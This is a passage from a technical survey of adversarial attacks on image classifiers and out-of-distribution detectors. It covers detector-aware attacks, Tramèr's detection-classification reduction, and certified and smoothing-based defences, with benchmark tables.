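A small network then uses the 43 numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked. It was trained on clean images and PGD images, then tested on four other attacks, with three datasets and three versions of CLIP. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. Two of the four attacks resemble PGD, so good results on them aren't very surprising. The lowest figures, all around 0.90, came from the Carlini-Wagner attack and from one that warps the image instead of changing its colours. These results are more informative because those two attacks are the least like PGD.

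Plain confidence was a much less reliable baseline, with AUROC ranging from 0.58 to 1.00. But on Tiny-ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, it did better than the response profile on four of the five attacks, even though the profile detector had been trained on every attack in that test.

All of these tests compare clean images with attacked ones, so they don't show whether a response profile would also reveal an OOD input. It might not. A photograph of a fox is OOD for a cat-and-dog classifier, but CLIP's training data probably included many foxes, so its responses to general prompts might look normal.

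### Attacks that take the detector into account

A detector-aware attacker knows the classifier's weights, the formula for the detection score, its calibration constants and usually the threshold. If the detector uses random noise, the attacker knows how the defender generates it but not the specific values.

Keeping a detector secret gives little protection. The adversarial images that the TriScore team made to evade their own detector also evaded several others, including the energy and softmax scores, at least 99% of the time.

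Detectors have a bad record against such attackers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and defeated all of them.

*TriScore* includes a test of this kind, with 2,000 images per network and a max-norm budget of 4/255. The team designed the attack to cause misclassification and evade the detector at the same time, and varied the weight given to evasion. The table gives the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected when the threshold flagged 5% of clean images.

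| Network | Attack ignores the detector | Attacker's best setting | Most weight on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

Swin-T looked the safest of the four against an attack that ignored the detector, but it was the least safe against one that also tried to evade it. Results from the first kind of attack are therefore a poor guide to the second, even as a rough ranking. The attacker's settings also matter (last column). An attacker who puts too much weight on evading the detector often fails to fool the classifier, so a researcher who tested only that setting would have reported a fairly strong defence.

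Kalita and Singh found a similar trade-off for their consistency score, on four of their networks.

| Budget and weight on evasion | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255, none | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255, moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255, heavy | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255, none | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255, moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255, heavy | 9% | 0.05 |

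When the attack puts a heavy weight on evading the detector, detection fails. The attacked images become more stable than clean ones, so the detector rates them as especially normal. But very few of them still fool the classifier. The detection AUROC counts an accepted image as a miss even if the attack on it has failed, so it overstates the problem. Among attacked images at this setting, the score still separated wrong predictions from correct ones well, with an AUROC of 0.86 at the smaller budget and 0.82 at the larger.

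Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this one attack, it is hard for an image to fool the model and keep its prediction stable at the same time. This is plausibly because a perturbation must be more robust to preserve the wrong answer through blurring, rotation and compression than to produce it once, and a small perturbation budget may not allow that.

The moderate settings are less reassuring. At 8/255, 86% of the attacks still changed the prediction, while the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Kalita and Singh do not report the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected, the figure that matters most to a defender. They also tried only three weights, whereas the TriScore team tried six and got its best results with low to moderate ones. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks and do not claim robustness.

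Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their response profile with four scores based on the geometry of CLIP's embeddings, generating separate detector-aware attacks against each. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the profile had an AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of small photographs, while the other four were between 0.65 and 0.75. The same attacks were much easier to detect when they ignored the profile, which then had an AUROC of at least 0.98 with the same type of network. The profile's remaining advantage over the other scores could mean that it is harder to evade, or that its 43 numbers are harder for this particular attack to optimise. AutoAttack broke earlier defences, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

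### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, although the classifier may be too slow to be practical. Detecting adversarial examples is therefore much closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than many researchers have assumed. They expected detection to be easier because the detector doesn't need to work out what the image shows.

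In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can answer "reject" instead of naming a class. It is robust on an image $x$ of class $y$ if it answers $y$ for $x$ itself and either $y$ or "reject" for every altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would count as robust.

Given a possibly attacked image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

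1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it names a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and give the class it names there.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on $x$ and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its answer is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because the original image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other image $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality,

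$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

At this distance the detector must either reject $x'$ or assign it the correct class. It accepted $x'$, so the class it assigned is correct. The new classifier is therefore correct under attack on every image for which the detector was robust.

For the cat-and-dog classifier, suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker changes a picture of a cat by 4/255. The detector rejects the changed picture. The classifier then searches every picture within 4/255 of the changed one and finds one that the detector accepts. That picture is at most 8/255 from the original cat, so the detector must have labeled it a cat.

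Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. The simplest such code sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result, such as 001 or 011, is not a valid message. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the search in step 2 is like looking for the nearest one.

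The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects any input that has a differently classified point within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves an image by up to $\varepsilon$ and gets a wrong answer accepted. The classifier must then assign that wrong class to every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of the new image. But the midpoint between the new image and the original is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier gets it right. The drawback is that the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

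### What published detectors were claiming

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's results are believable. Tramèr estimated how often each of 14 published detectors would be right under attack, counting a rejected attack as a success. He subtracted three error rates from 100%: the share of clean images the detector flags, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This can count the same image twice, so the claimed accuracy may have been higher than his estimate. He compared each estimate with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers he could find at half the perturbation budget.

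For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a more robust classifier than any known at the time. For example, the results of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 20/255, implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255. The best actual classifier reached 59%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model now on RobustBench has about 75% accuracy at the smaller budget of 8/255, so 81% at 10/255 would still be a record.

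One detector could not have worked as claimed on MNIST. The claim covered perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed perturbations that large can replace an image of a 4 with an image of a 9.

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of the 12 but not all. The kernel density detector implied 43% where the best classifier had 36%, and another detector implied 7% where the best had 5%. The detectors' reported figures imply such classifiers only if those figures hold for every perturbation within the budget, which is in doubt because many of the original papers tested only a few fixed attacks.

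Defences with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255, and a separate certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. A weak attack can make a detector look more successful than it is, but it can't inflate these proven figures, so the match suggests that the option to reject lets a defence withstand about twice the budget and not much more.

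### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a practical detector could still exist even if no practical classifier is equally robust. Step 2 requires searching a huge set of images for one that a neural network accepts, and no known efficient method does this reliably.

Tramèr doubts that the slowness of the classifier in his construction makes a very robust detector much more plausible. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector did and is slow only at test time. As far as anyone knew in 2022, robust classifiers were limited by a lack of data, not computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training could reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and still do much worse on attacked test images. If extra computation at test time doesn't help, a very robust detector would be as surprising as a very robust classifier. But this argument rests on experience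 and could turn out to be wrong.

The proof also needs a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality, as the max norm and the Euclidean norm do. Attacks that paste a patch onto an image are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels the patch covers. That measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Most importantly for a unified detector, the theorem does not cover unperturbed OOD inputs. Its definition of robustness concerns only images within $\varepsilon$ of a correctly labelled picture from the training distribution. A picture of a fox is not within $\varepsilon$ of any picture of a cat or dog, so the detector can accept or reject it without affecting the proof. A detector could therefore catch every fox without implying anything about robust classification. A detector built from a perfectly robust cat-and-dog classifier might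 still accept foxes, as long as the classifier's answer doesn't change for images near them.

The two halves of the unified task therefore differ in kind. Detecting OOD inputs means recognising kinds of input the detector has never seen, and there is no general limit on how well it can do this on a given benchmark. A strong enough method for detecting adversarial examples would also solve a second well-known problem. A high score on OOD benchmarks is no evidence that a detector can detect adversarial examples that well.

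### Testing a batch instead of a single image

A detector that is too weak to judge one image may still notice that something is wrong with many, but how many it needs depends on how much of the batch comes from an attacker. If an attacker has perturbed a share $q$ of the $n$ images, and this shifts their scores by $s$ standard deviations on average, the average score of the batch moves by about

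$$q\,s\,\sqrt n$$

standard errors. TriScore's average AUROC on attacked images was about 0.66, which corresponds to $s = 0.58$ if clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. When every image is attacked, a batch of 50 moves by 4.1 standard errors, and a test that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean batches would catch 99% of attacked ones. When only one image in ten is attacked, the same reliability takes about 5,000 images. The required batch grows with $1/q^2$, so a batch test is good at noticing a flood of attacks and bad at noticing a single one.

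Using a batch also makes it easier to catch both kinds of input with one score. Networks are very confident about many clean images, so high confidence on a single image is not unusual. But it is suspicious if confidence is very high on nearly every image in a batch, or unusually low throughout. The test can therefore check for a shift in either direction, which would catch both the PGD images and the house numbers in Kalita and Singh's experiment. If a batch contains both, the two shifts can cancel out in the average, but comparing the whole distribution of scores with that of clean images avoids this.

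The same comparison makes evasion harder for an attacker who knows about the detector. An image passes a threshold if it looks normal enough, but a batch test also requires the attacked images together to have the same spread of scores as clean ones. The heavily evasive attacks on the consistency score would fail this test because they made the images more stable than real photographs. An attacker who knew about the batch test could aim for a typical score instead of the best possible one, or mix a few attacked images into many clean ones.

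A positive result for a batch of images doesn't identify which ones are abnormal, or whether the cause is an attack, a new class or a change in the weather. The system also has to collect enough images before it can test them. That delay may be acceptable for an online service that receives thousands of pictures from one account, but not for a car approaching a junction.

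## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs that have been perturbed

An attacker can also target only the OOD detector, not the classifier. In a system trained to tell cats from dogs, a slight change to a picture of a fox can make the detector accept it as normal. A slight change to a picture of a cat can make the detector reject it, and such false alarms matter if every alarm stops a car or calls in a human reviewer.

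If $S$ is a detection score that is high for normal inputs, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} S(x+\delta)\ \text{ if } x \text{ is OOD}, \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} S(x+\delta)\ \text{ if } x \text{ is normal}$$

A robust detector makes the same decision for every $\delta$ within the budget.

Ordinary adversarial examples are a poor test of a detector's robustness because they target the classifier instead. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked both the classifier and the detector in OSAD, a CIFAR-10 defence whose developers had attacked only the classifier. Attacking the classifier cut its accuracy to 42% but left the detector with an AUROC of 0.81. Attacking the detector left the classifier's accuracy at 78% but cut the AUROC to 0.54.

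### Why a detector inherits the weakness

Most detection scores are smooth functions of the same network that adversarial examples fool. For a score computed from the logits, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x S = \sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla_x z_j$$

For the energy score, each factor $\partial S/\partial z_j$ is the probability $p_j$. If the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, the gradient of the score is almost the same as the gradient of that class's logit. The detection score therefore changes quickly with the input if the logits do.

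To a first approximation, an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ per input value can change the score $S$ by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x S\|_1$. If the gradient's entries have an average absolute value of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 4.8. In Liu and colleagues' example for the energy score, the scores of a normal photograph and a house number differed by only 4.1.

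Scores based on features have the same problem, since the features also depend on the pixels. The Mahalanobis score may make it worse, because it magnifies small changes in the features along directions in which normal images hardly vary.

### How far the scores fall

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the strongest detectors of the time on the hard task of telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which look alike and differ only in their classes. The best detectors had an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with roughly 0.96 for people. Most of them used a large vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image dataset. The CLIP detector instead compared each image with the names of the normal and OOD classes.

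Fort perturbed only the OOD images, with repeated FGSM steps and a max-norm budget of 1/255.

| Score | OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | below 0.10 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 0.994 | 0.345 |
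| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 0.972 | 0.432 |

Unaltered house numbers from SVHN are easier to detect than unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but they were no harder to disguise. The relative Mahalanobis score was much more robust than the other scores on CIFAR-10, but most of that advantage disappeared on SVHN. Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. With the relative score, the AUROC after the attack was 0.79 for the pair and about 0.69 for each network alone. (Fort's table lists the pair's drop in AUROC as 9.05 points, but the other figures in the table give 19.05.) Fort chose the step size arbitrarily and attacked 128 images, so a more careful attack might narrow these differences.

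The figures also depend on whether the attacker changes the image before or after it is enlarged. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the system first enlarges the 32 by 32 originals, and the attack changed the enlarged version. When Fort attacked the originals with the same budget, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 0.93. This fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that vulnerability grows with the number of input values, since the enlarged image has 144 times as many as the original.

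Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the normal images, the OOD images, or both, using the larger budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets. The last three rows show results for defences against this kind of attack.

| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
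| Adversarially trained classifier, softmax | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that almost all earlier methods do worse than random under attack. This is true of the last column, where the best earlier result was 0.415, but it overstates the results in the two columns before it, where several earlier defences stayed slightly above 0.5. Attacking both groups is also a very demanding test, since the attacker can use the full perturbation budget to move each group towards the other.

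Newer post-hoc scores have not solved the problem. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked the OOD images shown to an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The AUROC of the softmax score was 0.58 at a budget of 2/255, 0.25 at 4/255 and 0.04 at 8/255, and the energy score did about the same. fDBD, a 2024 score based on the distance to decision boundaries, did better but still fell to 0.18 at 8/255.

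### Training on worst-case outliers

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated pictures, works well on clean OOD images but does nothing for perturbed ones, so the obvious repair is to perturb the outliers during training. ACET, which Hein and colleagues first used with noise images, can also use photographs as the outliers $u_j$. The training objective is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|\hat u_j-u_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \log\max_k p_k(\hat u_j)$$

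The first term is the usual loss on normal images. The second penalises the highest confidence that PGD can find near each outlier. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two.

ATOM also perturbs only the outliers, and it selects the most informative ones to train on. ALOE, the method of *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), perturbs the normal images as well, to raise their classification loss. Its developers used a budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it with 8/255 for their comparison, but it still did poorly at that budget.

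ATD, the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, separates detection from classification. An adversarially trained network extracts features, and a small discriminator distinguishes normal features from OOD ones. The discriminator is trained on perturbed normal images, perturbed pictures of food, and OOD features from a generator trained to fool it. The team left the generated features unperturbed because attacking them made the results worse. ATD had by far the best AUROC under attack, even though it was tested against 100-step PGD and most of its competitors against only ten steps.

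It is hard to know how far to trust such results. When a network has learned to be unsure about outliers, its output can be constant around one, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves, even though a confident point lies nearby. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) therefore started their attacks from several points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and added an attack that needs no gradients. They found both ACET and ATOM much less robust than earlier work had claimed. On house numbers with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the AUROC of their retrained CIFAR-10 version of ACET fell from 0.99 to 0.05.

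A year earlier, the same three researchers had measured 0.88 for ACET under attack at that budget. They used a different network, set of outliers and attack, so the attack alone may not explain the gap. Meinke and colleagues also report that training ACET and ATOM is erratic and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

### Certificates from interval bounds

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute an upper bound on the network's confidence within the perturbation budget around an outlier. This bound is a certificate that holds for every perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't depend on whether an attack was strong enough to find the most confident point. They compute it with interval bound propagation, which replaces every value in the network with a lower and an upper limit.

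Take a single ReLU unit with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.2. Its inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, so it outputs $1.2 - 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.2$. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the first lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The weighted sum is largest when the input with the positive weight is at its upper limit and the other is at its lower limit:

$$2(0.7) - 3(0.3) + 0.2 = 0.7$$

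The opposite choice gives the smallest value:

$$2(0.5) - 3(0.5) + 0.2 = -0.3$$

The ReLU turns −0.3 into 0, so the unit's output must lie between 0 and 0.7. These limits become the input intervals for the next layer, and so on up to the logits.

The limits are exact for one unit but become looser with depth, because interval arithmetic does not track how units depend on each other. Suppose two units always have the same value, which lies between 0 and 0.7, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.7 to 0.7.

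At the last layer, the method bounds how far each logit can rise above each of the others, and this limits the confidence. If none of ten logits can lead any other by more than 1, no class can have a probability above

$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-1}} = 0.23$$

Their training method, GOOD, directly lowers this kind of bound for the outliers. For one picture of a chimpanzee, it guarantees that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence stays below 22.7% under every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 0.01.

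Guaranteed AUROC applies the same idea to a whole test set by scoring each OOD image at its upper limit. With house numbers as the normal data, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of at least 0.97 against CIFAR-100 photographs with a budget of 0.03, and the classifier was still 96.3% accurate. CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and requiring low confidence around those pictures also lowers confidence on normal images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore tried applying the worst-case bound only to the easiest outliers in each batch. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images with a budget of 0.01.

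| Share of outliers under the worst-case bound | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.903 | 0.324 | 0.118 |
| 60% | 0.886 | 0.426 | 0.349 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

So the strongest guarantee costs 23 points of clean AUROC and is still only slightly better than chance.

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids most of this cost by certifying only a small extra network. This discriminator estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is normal, and an ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities $p_f$. The two combine as

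$$\hat p(y\mid x) = q(x)\,p_f(y\mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

Meinke and Hein had used almost the same formula with a density model in place of the discriminator. Even if an attack makes the classifier completely certain, the combined confidence can't exceed $\frac{K-1}{K}q(x)+\frac1K$. With ten classes and a discriminator whose output provably stays below 0.3 throughout the ball, the limit is 0.37. This guarantee holds for any classifier architecture. Restricting the discriminator's final-layer weights also makes the combined confidence approach $1/K$ far from the data, where ReLU networks are otherwise overconfident.

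The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images and a budget of 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| GOOD (80%) | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
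| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy and clean AUROC of outlier exposure, hence "almost for free" in the title. Its guaranteed AUROC is close to its AUROC under attack, so no attack within this budget could lower it much further. But an AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing, and with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was only 0.20.

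The discriminator also has a hidden trade-off. Alone, it had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.66 but a clean AUROC of only 0.73, because its predictions for many normal images were uncertain. Meinke and colleagues corrected this by adding 3 to its logit, which multiplies the odds that an image is normal by about 20. In the example above, that would raise the limit on the discriminator from 0.3 to 0.90 and the limit on the confidence from 0.37 to 0.91.

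They also found that no current method, including theirs, could guarantee a useful false positive rate when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. The certificate is therefore of little use to someone who has to set a threshold. Robustness to one kind of change also does not carry over to others. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that GOOD and ACET, both trained against max-norm changes, were clearly vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or stretching the image.

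### Generating better outliers

All of these methods depend on outliers that resemble the inputs the system will encounter. Training on pictures of food, for example, does little to help a detector with foxes. Several teams have therefore generated outliers close to the normal data. RODEO, which *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) cites, exposes the detector to outliers adapted to its training set.

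In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from a normal picture, say of a panda. A language model that accepts images lists the other things in the scene, such as bamboo, and a diffusion model repaints the picture around them. The gradient of the energy score steers the repainting towards a picture that still scores as normal. This resembles an attack on the detector, but it produces a realistic new picture and has no perturbation budget. Fine-tuning CLIP on such pictures raised the AUROC on unperturbed ImageNet tests by 2.8 points over earlier methods and lowered FPR95 by 11.1 points. Detection took less than 2 milliseconds longer per image, though generating the training pictures requires a diffusion model.

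*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a method that requires less computation. They generated about 10,000 unrealistic images with a network trained on the normal data, changed each one with a single FGSM step that moved its energy score closer to those of normal images, and fine-tuned the classifier for ten epochs. The table gives the average AUROC of the energy score on eight unperturbed OOD sets.

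| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| Generated outliers | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 0.966 | 0.911 |
| Generated outliers with the FGSM step | 0.968 | 0.937 |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Random noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain outliers on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100, so the adversarial direction contributes less than the noise does.

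The fine-tuned networks also resisted perturbed OOD images much better than networks trained on plain outliers. But Botschen and colleagues tested this only with FGSM, the attack they had used in training. FGSM-trained classifiers have often failed against PGD, so these networks could too.

### Smoothing a finished detector

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio's method, ROSS, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to the image 25 times, computes an existing detection score for each copy, and takes the median $m$. It also measures how unstable the score is, using the median distance $s$ of the 25 scores from $m$. Normal images tend to have steadier scores, so ROSS gives a bonus for stability, but only above a threshold $t$ that 95% of normal images exceed:

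$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(t,m) + \max(0,\,m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

With $t=0.6$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an image with a median of 0.9 scores 2.4 if $s=0.01$ and 1.05 if $s=0.1$. An image with a median of 0.4 scores 0.4 however stable its scores are. Without the threshold, some very unfamiliar images would get a bonus for consistently low scores.

The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for fDBD alone and with ROSS.

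| Budget | fDBD, normal attacked | fDBD, OOD attacked | With ROSS, normal attacked | With ROSS, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.762 | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 4/255 | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.743 | 0.746 |
| 8/255 | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

The improvement is large, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255, ROSS still accepted 82% of the attacked OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC at that budget was below 0.5.

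These attacks also targeted fDBD, not ROSS. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the largest change the attacker can make, so a perturbation that raises the score of one exact image may do much less to 25 noisy copies. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would optimise the average score over many copies. Stoica and colleagues tried this at 4/255 with five copies and found it about 3 AUROC points weaker than the direct attack. They argue that averaging makes the gradient too noisy to help. The test was small and earlier defences have fared poorly, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits on robustness.

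Running 25 copies in parallel on one graphics card took only 1.2 times as long as computing the plain softmax score. The larger drawback is a lower clean AUROC. With another base score, GEN, raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the clean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.85, while the AUROC for OOD images attacked at 8/255 rose from 0.19 to 0.54. Raising the noise to 0.25 lowered both, to 0.59 and 0.50 respectively.

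### Whether robust classifiers are better detectors

Most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training weakens detection of ordinary, unperturbed OOD inputs, although it could in principle help by making a classifier less dependent on fragile patterns. Botschen and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation in which Liwei Song and colleagues found that making classifiers more robust tends to weaken their OOD detection. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, an adversarially trained classifier had a clean AUROC of only 0.735 with the softmax score. A variant of adversarial training that sacrifices less accuracy reached 0.770.

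Lost accuracy is a plausible cause. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that, among adversarially trained classifiers, those with higher clean accuracy also detected OOD inputs better. Across all the models it compared, however, accuracy and detection performance were almost unrelated, so a more accurate classifier is not always a better detector.

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced ATD's adversarially trained feature extractor with an ordinary one, ATD's clean AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.706. This result favours robust features, but it may be weak evidence that they separate clean images better. ATD's discriminator trains on perturbed images, and perturbations scramble an ordinary network's features, so the ordinary extractor may have made the discriminator's training data useless.

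The clearer gains come from perturbing the outliers and leaving the normal images alone. Botschen and colleagues also tried perturbing both, and detection became significantly worse. Robustness around outliers conflicts less with classification because the network has no classes to tell apart there and can give low confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with certificates around outliers, the same as with ordinary training. A classifier trained with the same kind of interval bounds to certify its answers on normal images reached 71.2%, at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. Tramèr's reduction, which ties robust detection to robust classification, concerns images near normal ones, so it doesn't rule out making detection robust around outliers with little loss of accuracy.

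The drawback is that the second attack, making a normal image look OOD, remains possible. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave it out, arguing that some perturbed normal images are so atypical that a detector should reject them, whereas an imperceptible change can never turn a fox into a cat. Leaving it out is reasonable when a rejected image only goes to a person, but less so when a car brakes every time its detector rejects an image, because an attacker could stop the car with a slightly altered road sign.
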